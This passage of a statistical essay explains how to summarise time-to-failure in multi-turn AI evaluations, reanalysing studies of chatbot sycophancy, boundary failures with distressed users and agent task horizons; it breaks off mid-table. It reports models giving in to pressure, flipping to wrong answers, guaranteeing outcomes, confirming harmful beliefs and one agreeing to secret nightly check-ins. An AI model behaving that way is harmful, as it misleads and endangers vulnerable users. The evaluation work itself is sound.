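The restricted mean time to failure avoids this by counting each conversation that never fails as lasting the whole horizon H:

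RM(H) = the average of min(T, H) = S(0) + S(1) + … + S(H − 1)

*Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) gives this discrete-time form. The two expressions are equal because S(t − 1) is the probability that a conversation reaches turn t without an earlier failure, and adding these probabilities gives the average number of turns reached. For model B, the first seven terms are 1 and the last three are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the total is 9.4.

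The sum also handles censored conversations. In the earlier five-turn example, a server fault cut off one conversation after turn 3, and the survival curve gives a restricted mean of 4.08 turns. Treating that conversation as a failure at turn 3 would give 3.9.

The restricted mean depends on the horizon. With a limit of eight turns instead of ten, it would be 6.0 for model A, 7.9 for B and 8.0 for C, which puts C first. It also treats a failure at the last turn the same as no failure, since min(10, 10) is 10. Adding up S(1) to S(H) instead counts that failure. This sum is the average number of sound turns before the first failure, and it equals RM(H) − F(H).

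The restricted mean, the failure rate and the mean turn among failures, m, are linked:

RM(H) = (1 − F(H)) × H + F(H) × m

A reader who knows two of three figures (the share of runs that never failed, the restricted mean and the average failure time among failed runs) can work out the third and so check published results. Bogdanov and colleagues report a median of 17 steps for the marshmallow test, which they describe as the median among runs that failed. About 82% of runs never failed, and the restricted mean is 16.47. If successful runs count as 19, because the steps are numbered from 0 to 19, the failures came at about step 5 on average. That average would be too low for half of them to have come at step 17 or later. The unrounded median, 16.98, is probably an average of separate medians for the test's 512 combinations of model and conditions.

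### Boundary failures in mental-health conversations

The difference between the two means matters in *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether chatbots fail when a distressed user keeps asking for comfort. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 profiles of virtual patients, each with a life situation, a psychological weak point, a plan for 20 turns and a list of replies that would count as a failure. There were six kinds of failure: guaranteeing that all will be well, taking on a professional role, presenting the chatbot as the user's main support, confirming a harmful belief, condoning self-harm and giving direct medical advice.

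DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 each talked with patients played by GPT-5.2, which also judged each reply. Each conversation ended at the first failure or after 20 turns. The patients applied two kinds of pressure. Scripted patients followed a written plan regardless of the model's replies, with everyday topics for six turns, small requests up to turn 12 and hard demands after that. Adaptive patients changed their approach after each reply and pushed harder wherever the model had begun to give in.

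One patient was a 29-year-old rural father, recently sober, who distrusted the health system and wanted the chatbot to be his private sponsor. Gemini agreed to "nightly, strict, and confidential" check-ins, and the judge recorded this agreement as a failure.

Cheng and colleagues found that the two kinds of pressure caused failures about equally often, in 87.3% and 88% of conversations, but that adaptive pressure cut the average failure turn from 9.21 to 4.64. They describe the scripted averages as being "for the breached conversations", so these averages leave out conversations that lasted all 20 turns without failing. Weighting each model's mean by its number of failures gives exactly 9.21, which confirms this. The restricted means below are calculated from the published rates and averages.

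| Model | Scripted: failed | Mean turn, failures only | Restricted mean | Adaptive: failed | Mean turn, failures only | Restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 9.4 | 88% | 3.64 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 11.2 | 88% | 6.25 | 7.9 |
| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.69 | 11.2 | 88% | 4.02 | 5.9 |
| All three | 87.3% | 9.21 | 10.6 | 88% | 4.64 | 6.5 |

The main conclusion still holds. The overall failure rates are nearly equal, so leaving out the successes distorts both averages by a similar amount, and the drop is 4.1 turns instead of 4.6.

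Using the restricted mean changes the comparison between models. Under scripted pressure, Grok-3 has the earliest mean failure turn and so looks the weakest, but it failed least often, and its restricted mean ties with Gemini's for the best. Judged by the mean among failures, adaptive pressure also appears to have hurt DeepSeek most, by 5.5 turns against 4.7 for Grok. By the restricted mean, Grok lost most, 5.2 turns against DeepSeek's 3.8, because its failure rate rose from 78% to 88% while DeepSeek's fell from 98% to 88%. Cheng and colleagues give confidence intervals for the drops, but these also cover only the conversations that failed, and the set of patients in those conversations differs between the two kinds of pressure.

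The scripted average of about 9 also partly reflects when the hard requests began, because a patient who discusses everyday matters for six turns gives the model little chance to fail before turn 7.

Guarantees were the most common failure, making up 56.5% of failures under scripted pressure and 48.5% under adaptive pressure. Some criteria are broad. For example, a reply such as "You are right" can count as confirming a harmful belief. The same model played the patient and judged the replies, and the manual check covered the logs of only 20 patients. Cheng and colleagues say the results describe how boundaries fail under pressure and do not estimate the risk to real patients.

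### Summaries from sycophancy benchmarks

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench, the five-turn benchmark mentioned earlier, with two summary metrics. One of them, turn of flip, is meant to be the average first turn at which the model leaves the expected position. But the printed formula takes the minimum of a yes/no indicator, which gives 0 or 1 instead of a turn, and it has no rule for conversations that never flip.

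Judging by the study's results, turn of flip is most likely the average number of turns the model held its position, which is the sum of S(1) to S(5). OpenAI's o3-mini scored 4.97 in debates, so a conversation without a flip probably counts as five. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.83, which would be impossible if the earliest flip counted as turn 1. The table of invented models calculates turn of flip as this sum.

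A five-turn limit can hide differences between the best models. Four of the 11 models tested in debates scored 4.85 or more, and a longer test might have separated them. Percentage gains in such a score are also easy to misread. The study reports that telling a model to answer as "Andrew", an independent thinker, improved the score by up to 63.8% in debates. That figure matches Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gain of 3.19 turns, from 0.83 to 4.02, divided by the five-turn maximum, although its new score is nearly five times the old one.

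Turn of flip also mixes failures caused by giving in with failures caused by missing knowledge. When a model had failed to challenge a false premise, Hong and colleagues asked it directly whether the premise was true. The models identified it as false in 51% to 75% of cases, so the remaining failures may be due to missing knowledge.

Number of flips counts how often the model changes sides between neighbouring turns, in either direction. A model that gives in at turn 2 and never recovers has one flip, while one that gives in at turn 2 and corrects itself at turn 3 has two and looks worse. A model that is wrong in every reply has none, which is the best possible score. The metric is useful alongside turn of flip because it can reveal wavering. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 2.63 flips out of a possible four.

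*TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar measure, "resilience to switching", as the number of turns a model takes to switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one. The paper doesn't specify how to score models that never switch. Its result tables give accuracy after each of up to seven follow-up messages and the average rate at which answers changed, instead of this measure.

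Time to failure cannot be calculated from those tables, because a model can return to the right answer after giving a wrong one. Claude Haiku's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 77% after one follow-up to 30% after seven when the user kept favouring a wrong answer. When the user gave false reasons instead, accuracy went from 68% to 63% and then back to 69%. In some conversations the model must have switched to a wrong answer and then back, but the averages don't show how many. How often models change their answers is even harder to interpret, because models that started with a wrong answer changed it much more often than models that started with a right one.

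### Weighting early turns more heavily

Some researchers want early failures to count for more. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, gave six models multiple-choice questions followed by eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert. For each conversation they write s(i) = 1 if the answer in round i is still correct and 0 if it is not, and define position-weighted consistency as

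PWC = s(0) + γ × s(1) + γ² × s(2) + … + γ^(n − 1) × s(n − 1)

where n is the number of rounds and γ, the discount, is below 1/2. They used γ = 0.45. With eight rounds the highest possible score is then 1.815, and the first round alone contributes 1, or 55% of it. The first three rounds contribute 91% and the last one 0.2%.

The limit of 1/2 ensures that each round weighs more than all later rounds together, so the first round in which two conversations differ always decides which scores higher. A model that gets the first round right and the other seven wrong scores 1.0, while a model that gets the first round wrong and the other seven right scores 0.815. Quick recovery raises the score, as Li and colleagues intended, but recovery can never outweigh an earlier mistake.

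The measure does pick up differences that an average hides. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were both right in about 42% of follow-up rounds, but Gemini scored 1.25 and Llama 1.45 because Gemini's errors tended to come sooner. In a long test, however, late failures barely change the score. If replies stay bad after the first failure, models B and C both score 1.82, although B fails in four conversations and C in all ten.

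Li and colleagues also report the average first sway round, the first round in which an answer changes between right and wrong. If a conversation never sways, their formula assigns it one more than the number of rounds, but their text assigns it −1. For the invented models A, B and C, the formula gives averages of 8.1, 10.0 and 9.0, so B ranks first. The rule in the text gives −0.3, 2.8 and 9.0, so C ranks first. The published averages probably follow the formula, since GPT-4o had both the highest accuracy and the highest average sway round. In their later survival study, Li and colleagues kept the benchmark's rules for marking answers but measured the time to the first error, which requires no discount.

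### Graded scores and half-lives

All the summaries so far treat each reply as either good or bad. The area under the strength curve, which Tang and colleagues use for SPINE, also takes account of partial concessions. With their judge's scale from 4 (firm) to 0 (collapse), the area for one conversation of up to T turns is

(sum of the scores before the collapse) / (4 × T)

with every turn from the collapse onwards counting as zero. The published figure is the average over all conversations, and 1 would mean full strength at every turn.

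If a model always held its position at full strength until it collapsed, the area under the curve would equal the average number of sound turns divided by T. Any shortfall is due to partial concessions. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.6 Terra's average strength on false beliefs was about 3.1 out of 4 before collapse.

A firm model that collapses can have nearly the same area under the curve as a vague one that never does. A model that scores 4 for twelve turns and then collapses gets 0.48, and one that scores 2 for all 25 turns gets 0.50. A model that doesn't engage with the user can also score well, as the Olmo model did by repeating the same reply.

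A half-life is the number of turns after which half of the conversations would have failed if the hazard were constant:

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h)

The constant hazard h is the number of failures divided by the total number of turns at risk, or F(H) / RM(H). Unlike the median, the half-life can be calculated whenever at least one conversation fails, but it may lie far beyond the end of the test. Model A's half-life of 16.7 turns comes from a ten-turn test in which every failure happened in the first two turns. Model C's is 5.9 turns, although none of its conversations failed before turn 9. The half-life is reliable only to the extent that the hazard is constant, which researchers dispute for agents.

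### When an early failure is worse, and when a late one is

Each summary implies a penalty for a failure at turn t. In a pass rate, the penalty is the same at every turn. In a restricted mean, it is H − t, so it grows by one for each turn earlier the failure occurs. In position-weighted consistency, a failure that starts at turn 5 and lasts to the end gets about 4% of the penalty of one that starts at turn 1. Researchers can pick the summary whose penalties best match the harm failures cause.

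Early failures are worse when the user builds on the first answer, as when a wrong diagnosis shapes every later question. Li and colleagues argue that early changes of answer are more serious in high-stakes fields such as medicine, though they did not measure the harm. Cheng and colleagues add that people often turn to a chatbot briefly, at an emotional peak, and may seize on any promise it makes.

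Early failures also affect more people, because every conversation has a first turn and few have a fiftieth. A developer who knows how long real conversations last can take this into account. If L is the length of a conversation, the share that will contain a failure is

the sum, over turns t, of Pr(L ≥ t) × (F(t) − F(t − 1))

provided that the length doesn't depend on how the conversation is going. If 90% of conversations last three turns and 10% last ten, the failure rates are 30% for model A, 4% for B and 10% for C. If all of them last ten turns, the rates are 30%, 40% and 100%. Model A is the worst choice for the first product and the best for the second.

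Late failures are worse when something valuable has accumulated by then. An agent that corrupts a project at step 190 may destroy 189 steps of work. If the harm is proportional to the turn at which the failure happens, the average harm per conversation is 0.4 for model A, 3.4 for B and 9.0 for C, the reverse of the ranking by mean failure turn. In the marshmallow test, an agent that eats at step 19 gets one marshmallow, the same as an agent that eats at step 1, so its extra waiting raises the restricted mean but earns nothing. Trust can also accumulate, so a chatbot's promise of secrecy may do more harm to someone who has confided in it for 15 turns than to someone who has just started talking to it.

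When one failure does irreversible harm, the turn hardly matters, and the failure rate at the longest realistic length is the right summary.

### What to report together

No single number can rank models whose survival curves cross, as those of A, B and C do. If one model's curve is at or above another's at every turn, the failure rate and the restricted mean can't rank the model with the lower curve first at any horizon, but the mean time to failure among failed conversations can.

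A useful minimum is the restricted mean and the failure rate at two turns chosen in advance, one near the typical length of real conversations and one at the horizon. The failure rate at turn 1 belongs in a separate column. The median is worth adding if the curve reaches it, and the mean among failures should appear only next to the failure rate. The report should also state how it counts conversations that never fail and whether the clock starts at the opening question or the first challenge. Including the full curve, with the number at risk, lets readers calculate other summaries.

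The entry for model B would show that none of its 10 conversations failed at turn 1 or by turn 5, and that 4 failed by turn 10 (40%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 69%). It would also show a restricted mean of 9.4 of 10 turns and a median that was not reached. Model A's interval at turn 10 is 11% to 60%, so ten conversations are too few to tell which model fails less often.

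## Testing whether the risk per turn changes with length

Before developers rely on a half-life, or use a 20-turn test to judge 50-turn conversations, they need to know whether the model's hazard stays the same from turn to turn. They can't tell from the survival curve alone, because it flattens in the same way whether the model becomes safer as a conversation goes on or the riskiest conversations fail first. Most of the debate so far has concerned agents, where failure means not completing a task, so an agent that can't fix a bug has failed even if it hasn't misbehaved.

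### The constant-hazard baseline

If the hazard is h at every turn, the share of conversations with no failure after T turns is

S(T) = (1 − h)^T

The steady model with the 1.1% hazard follows this curve. It fails more often in longer tests even though its risk per turn never changes. A lower pass rate in a longer test is therefore not evidence of degradation until it is compared with this baseline.

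Pass rates at two lengths are enough for a rough check. If the hazard is constant, doubling the length squares the share of conversations that survive, so if 80% get through 10 turns, 64% should get through 20. A share well below 64% suggests a rising hazard, and one well above it suggests a falling hazard. With the whole curve, a researcher can plot the logarithm of S(t) against t. A constant hazard gives a straight line, a rising one bends it downwards, and a falling one flattens it.

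A formal test takes three steps:

1. Estimate the single hazard that fits best, which is the total number of failures divided by the total number of turns at risk.
2. Multiply this h by the number at risk at each turn to get the failures expected there.
3. Compare the expected counts with the observed ones, using the likelihood-ratio statistic.

The statistic is

G = 2 × the sum, over turns t, of d(t) × ln(d(t) / (n(t) × h)) + (n(t) − d(t)) × ln((n(t) − d(t)) / (n(t) × (1 − h)))

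where d(t) is the number of failures and n(t) the number at risk, and a term with no failures counts as zero. For a 20-turn test of a model with a constant hazard, G exceeds about 30 only 5% of the time. The approximation is poor when a turn has fewer than about five expected failures, so late turns usually need grouping.

If the hazard had been constant with the same overall failure rate, the marshmallow test would have had about 810 failures at the first step. It had about 5,200, a difference so large that no formal test is needed.

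Gentle trends are much harder to detect. Suppose the true hazard is 1% in turns 1 to 10 and 2% in turns 11 to 20. Comparing the two halves is more sensitive than testing all 20 turns separately, but it still takes about 270 conversations to detect the difference 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

### How a mix of conversations imitates improvement

Rejecting a constant hazard doesn't prove that the model's behaviour changes with conversation length. Suppose a test contains 500 fragile conversations, with a hazard of 30% at every turn, and 500 sturdy ones, with a hazard of 2%. No conversation becomes safer or riskier as it goes on. The average numbers of conversations still at risk are as follows.

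| Turn | Fragile, at risk | Sturdy, at risk | Fragile share | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 120 | 461 | 21% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 417 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 1 | 341 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The pooled hazard falls by a factor of eight because the fragile conversations fail early and leave the risk set. If w(t) is the fragile share of the conversations at risk at turn t, then

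pooled hazard at turn t = w(t) × 30% + (1 − w(t)) × 2%

and only w(t) changes. The constant-hazard test firmly rejects a constant hazard here. The best single hazard is 6.7%, which predicts 67 failures at turn 1 instead of 160, and that turn alone adds about 103 to G.

Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, concluded that life tables that ignore differences between people underestimate how fast individuals age, because, as Vaupel later put it, "the frail tend to die first". Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, gave examples from outside demography. Released prisoners become less likely to reoffend as time passes, but this could happen without any of them reforming, because some may have had a low constant risk from the day of release and others a high one.

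Mixing can even hide a hazard that rises in every conversation. Suppose half the conversations are fragile, with a hazard that starts at 30% and gains one percentage point per turn, and the other half are sturdy, with a hazard that starts at 2% and gains a tenth of a point. The pooled hazard still falls from 16% at turn 1 to about 3.5% at turn 13 before it starts to rise slowly. In a ten-turn test, the model would seem to get steadily safer. Vaupel and Yashin describe the same effect for machines, where a batch of faulty units makes the early breakdown rate high and a short observation period shows only a decline.

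Pooled hazards can also mislead comparisons between models. A second model might have the same 2% hazard in sturdy conversations but only 10% in fragile ones, making it no riskier than the first model in any conversation. Yet its pooled hazard is higher from turn 8 onwards (4.5% against 3.3% at turn 10), because more of its fragile conversations are still running. This is a reason to compare late hazards only alongside the survival curves.

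Pooling conversations with different constant hazards can make the hazard seem to fall, because the less risky conversations survive longer, but it cannot make the hazard seem to rise. A falling pooled hazard, such as GPT-5.6 Terra's on false beliefs, is therefore weak evidence that a model grows more resistant. Pooling cannot explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise on the same questions, although the simulated user may have become more persuasive.

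Conversations in a real test can differ greatly in their risk of failure. Bogdanov and colleagues analysed the reasons agents gave for 13,780 failures in the marshmallow test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accounted for 4,545 of these failures and GPT-4o mini for 15. Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied its odds of eating at a given step by 8.65, compared with telling it to act as an adult. The steep drop in the pooled hazard after the first step must be partly due to impulsive models and personas leaving the risk set.

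### From a half-life to a falling hazard

The same confusion has shaped a debate about agents, which began with data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR gives agents software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR usually timed about four engineers on each task, but had to use an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks in the latest version.

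METR scores each run as a success or a failure and plots success against the time the task takes a human, so its curves don't show when an agent went wrong. The points for ten minutes and two hours come from different tasks, so drawing a survival curve through them means assuming that a two-hour task is like a ten-minute task that goes on longer.

Ord made that assumption in 2025, when he proposed that agents have a constant hazard per minute of human time. Under his model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Human success rates didn't fit as well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about 6% at 12 hours, but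 they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, but that mixing people of different ability would also produce this pattern. He warned in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could produce it in the agents' curves too.

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton replaced the constant hazard with a Weibull curve, a standard formula that lets the hazard change:

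S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls with time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Ord reported in February that Hamilton's estimates of κ clustered around 0.6 for agents and were about 0.37 for people. When κ is 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time the length doubles.

A second adjustable number always improves the fit, so Ord was persuaded instead by finding κ significantly below 1 for every agent. But the agents all attempted tasks from the same collection. If that collection mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length, the mix will lower every agent's κ, so the agreement between agents is much weaker evidence than the same result from separate sets of tasks.

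The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. If an agent succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks and its hazard is constant, it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks with a length of about 1.7 minutes. Under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, that length falls to about six seconds. METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull and gave 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

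### What a second run of the same task adds

Zhao showed in November 2026 that no curve of this kind, however precisely measured, can prove that the hazard falls within a task. The argument gives each task its own difficulty, Z, relative to other tasks of the same length. The agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is then

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where k describes how the hazard changes within a task, in the same way that κ describes the curve across tasks. Averaging p over many tasks gives the curve that METR can observe. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with shape κ can come from any k equal to or greater than κ, given a suitable spread of difficulties. An estimate of 0.6 is thus compatible with a hazard that falls slightly within each task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2). When Zhao simulated tasks that all had a constant hazard but differed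 in difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53.

Running the same task twice supplies the missing information. If the two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is p squared, and

p² = exp(−2 × Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of passing once at a task that is 2^(1/k) times as long and has the same Z. This holds for every task, so it also holds for the average if the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. The chance of passing twice at length t therefore equals the chance of passing once at length 2^(1/k) × t. On an axis where each unit is a doubling of length, the pass-twice curve is the ordinary curve shifted by 1/k.

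If the hazard is constant, the shift is exactly one doubling, so completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a two-hour task once. The table below applies the formula to an agent that succeeds on half of its 60-minute tasks. All three rows produce the same single-run curve, a log-logistic with a slope of 0.8.

| Hazard within each task | k | Length at which one run is as hard as two runs at 60 minutes | Both runs succeed at 60 minutes |
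|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 143 minutes | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 120 minutes | 36% |
| Rises | 2 | 85 minutes | 43% |

Agreement between runs on the same task shows how much tasks differ. If the agent always solves some 60-minute tasks and never solves others, it is as likely to pass a randomly chosen one twice as once. Much of the gradual decline in the pooled curve must then come from differences between tasks, and the decline for each individual task must be sharper.

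The conclusion about direction doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. Zhao proves that if the average hazard over a task never increases with the task's length, the shift is at least 1. A shift reliably below 1 is therefore evidence against both a constant and a falling hazard.

### Results on METR's runs

METR has published the outcomes of individual runs in two releases, one with 170 tasks and the other with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so they aren't independent tests. Zhao estimated the shift for 33 agents in the older release and 20 in the newer one, and found no agent whose 95% interval lay entirely above 1. Once repeated runs are taken into account, METR's runs provide no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks.

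The estimates suggest a rising hazard for the strongest agents. The table shows the five agents in the older release that have horizons of at least 100 minutes. It uses only pairs of runs launched at different times, because runs launched together might share a technical fault.

| Agent | Shift, 1/k | 95% interval | One run as hard as two runs at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 | 78 minutes |
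| o3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 | 79 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 | 74 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 | 81 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 | 71 minutes |

If the hazard were constant, every row of the last column would show 120 minutes. Zhao also cites a separate analysis of the same data, which found that the horizon for four successes in a row was about 2.3 times shorter than the single-run horizon. With a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter.

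The results from the newer release are less consistent. With all pairs of runs, nine of its ten strongest agents have intervals below 1. Pairs from different batches were available for only five of the ten, and with those pairs, three of the five have intervals below 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten did. Because the result depends on how METR obtained its human times, it can't yet support a firm claim about agents.

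Runs of the same task may also be less independent than the method requires, which would make the shift look too small and the hazard appear to rise. Zhao tested for extra agreement between runs launched together and found none, but the test would usually miss a modest amount. If METR reran hard tasks more often than easy ones, that could also bias the estimate.

The hardest assumption to defend is that an hour-long task resembles the first hour of a longer one. Without it, a k above 1 may mean only that tasks become difficult for an agent faster than their human time grows. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficulty for an agent relates to human time without fixing the shape of the relationship in advance. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Moving an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than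 moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The hazard per human minute would seem to drop between 2 and 30 minutes and climb after that, even if the agent worked the same way throughout.

Ord's constant hazard thus remains possible, despite later evidence that seemed to rule it out. Some evidence supports a rising hazard for a few agents, but only under assumptions that nobody can check in these data. To address this, Zhao proposes running agents on the same task at several lengths, as some experiments on what raises the risk already do.

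### Two studies of long agent tasks

Two other studies tested the baseline directly and disagreed. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, concluded that success follows a geometric law, another name for the constant-hazard curve. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, concluded that success declines faster than that curve.

| | Mittal | Khanal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 10,664 | 23,392 |
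| Models | 9, from 1.2 to 671 billion parameters where known | 10 with open weights |
| Measure of length | Number of dependent steps, 2 to 32 | Estimated human time, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours |
| Tasks at each length | The same four kinds, with more steps | 99 different tasks |
| Conclusion | Geometric in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task | Faster than geometric |

Mittal's tasks are simple and artificial. In one, the agent tracks account balances through a series of transactions. In another, it uses a lookup tool to follow a chain of nodes and can see each link only after reaching the previous node. A program checks the final answer. For each model and kind of task, Mittal compared a geometric curve with a straight line and a threshold, where success stays high up to some length and then collapses. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 cases.

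The tasks make this result likely, since a roughly equal chance of error at each step is natural when every step is of the same kind and a single mistake ruins the answer. But the chain-following task, which Mittal considers the most realistic, departs from the law. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 steps, so a constant hazard would give 76% with 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13%. The published rates are consistent with only about 15 runs at each length, but a gap of this size isn't plausibly due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B went from 67% to zero, where a constant hazard would give 45%.

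Mittal also claims that the hazard rises within a run, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But that average includes runs that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't measure the hazard. If agents rarely recover from an error, as Mittal reports, accuracy must fall over a run even if the chance of a first error stays constant.

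Pooling also affects other figures in the study. Mittal projects success rates of 42% for 8-step tasks and 24% for 100-step tasks, and attributes them to an average reliability of 0.61 per step. But 0.61 to the power 8 is only 2%, and to the power 100 it is practically zero. The projections look like an average of many separate curves, with the best combinations of model and task still succeeding long after the others have failed. An average like this declines slowly, as it does for the mixture of fragile and sturdy conversations, and would suggest a falling hazard to a reader who did not know it was an average.

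Khanal and colleagues used more realistic work in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks for each combination of field and length. The average pass rate was 76.3% for short tasks, 59.8% for medium, 50.5% for long and 52.1% for very long ones. To test the constant-risk baseline, they assumed that medium tasks are twice as long as short ones and long tasks four times as long. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so under constant risk it should have passed 0.758^4, or 33%, of long ones, but it passed 22.2%.

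That example is not typical, since by the same calculation eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the baseline predicts. Mistral Nemo, the study's other example, scored 12.1% on medium tasks against a predicted 28.6%, but exceeded the prediction on long ones.

The assumed lengths are also doubtful. Short tasks take a person up to 5 minutes and medium tasks take 5 to 30, so a medium task is about seven times as long, going by the midpoints of these ranges. With that ratio, the baseline for Mistral Nemo on medium tasks would be about 1%, far below the 12.1% the model achieved. Whether the data show a decline faster or slower than geometric therefore depends on a conversion that the study didn't measure.

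Much of the disagreement comes from using different tasks at each length. Khanal and colleagues report that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions by the agent, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. From short to very long tasks, the partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The average pass rate also rose slightly from long to very long tasks. A survival curve can never rise, so the very long tasks can't simply be long tasks with extra work at the end.

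Khanal and colleagues also cite, as evidence that errors compound, that GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of short tasks but 25% of very long ones. Every task had three to six subtasks regardless of length, so the first subtask was probably larger in a very long task than in a short one. An agent that fails more often at the very beginning has met a harder task, before its errors have had time to compound. The researchers also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, a limit that long tasks are more likely to reach.

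Mittal's design is the better test of whether length matters, because the kind of task stays the same. But most of its models date from 2024, and its tasks are much simpler than real work. Neither study measures the risk that an agent will do something harmful.

### Testing conversations with repeated runs

In conversation tests, researchers can observe the turn of failure directly, as Li and colleagues did, which avoids the main difficulty in the agent debate. The assumption Zhao could not test also holds by design if neither the model nor the user knows the turn limit, because the start of a long conversation is then the same as a shorter conversation.

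Differences between scenarios remain a problem, but two runs of each scenario are enough to deal with them. If a scenario has a constant hazard, the chance that two independent runs both get through t turns equals the chance that one run gets through 2t turns, since either way the model must avoid failure 2t times. The equality holds for every scenario, however risky, and so for the average over all of them. Researchers can compare these two shares:

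- the share of scenarios in which both runs get through t turns;
- the share of single runs that get through 2t turns.

The hazard within scenarios falls on average if the second share is larger and rises if it is smaller. The following table compares the mixture of fragile and sturdy conversations with a model that has the same pooled curve, but in which every scenario is equally risky and the hazard really falls.

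| | Mixed scenarios, constant hazard in each | Identical scenarios, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One run gets through 10 turns | 42% | 42% |
| Two runs both get through 10 turns | 33% | 18% |
| One run gets through 20 turns | 33% | 33% |

The first and third rows are the same for both models, so a test with one run per scenario could not distinguish the models. With 200 scenarios, each share has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the 15-point gap in the second column would be clear. The comparison covers only half the test's length, so a 20-turn test can compare the first ten turns with all twenty.

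With more runs, researchers can compare early and late hazards within each scenario. Suppose the 1,000 mixed conversations were 500 runs of each of two scenarios. The pooled hazard is 12.2% over turns 1 to 5 and 3.3% over turns 6 to 20. A single constant hazard for all 20 turns would predict about 413 failures in the later turns, but only about 202 occur. Calculating expected failures separately for each scenario, using its own hazard and turns at risk, gives 202 and removes the apparent improvement.

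This second method needs a fair number of runs per scenario. With only one run, a failure always falls on the last turn observed, so the hazard seems to rise. In a two-turn test with a constant hazard, the method would then predict half as many failures at turn 2 as actually occur. With ten runs per scenario and a hazard of 30%, the prediction is only about 4% too low.

Few published tests of conversations have the data for either method. SPINE ran each question once in its main test, so it can't distinguish a model that becomes more resistant under pressure from one that fails early on questions that are difficult for it. The marshmallow test averaged about 165 runs for each of its 512 combinations of model and conditions, enough to check whether the low hazard after the first step holds within each combination. Adjusting for features such as a question's subject or difficulty accounts only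 for differences that researchers recorded.

Repeated runs of one scenario can still diverge. A model that happens to open with a firm, well-argued reply may be more likely to stay firm, and an adaptive user will send different messages in each run. If the hazard falls within a scenario, surviving more turns could be making the model safer, or the surviving runs could have had a better start. To separate these explanations, researchers can freeze a transcript at, say, turn 5 and run the rest of the conversation many times from that point.

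## Finding what raises the risk

Repeated runs can show that the hazard changes within a conversation, but not why. Late turns have a longer transcript than early ones, and the user is usually saying something different. Many tests make the user more demanding as the conversation goes on. The scripted patients in the study by Cheng and colleagues kept to everyday topics for six turns and made hard demands only after turn 12. If a model's hazard jumps at turn 13 of such a test, the cause could be the longer transcript or the new demands, and more runs of the same script can't show which.

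*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions, held outside the laboratory, with a voice assistant for older adults. It marked 455 of the assistant's 4,338 replies as drifting from its function, boundaries or procedure. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of drifting replies rose from 3% in the first tenth of the session to 38% between 60% and 70% of the way through. In sessions about the person's past, it never exceeded 6%. This difference suggests that length alone does not cause drift.

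### Four ways to hold the content still

Researchers can separate length from content by controlling what comes before a message as well as the message itself.

| Design | What the researcher does | What a difference in failure rates shows |
|---|---|---|
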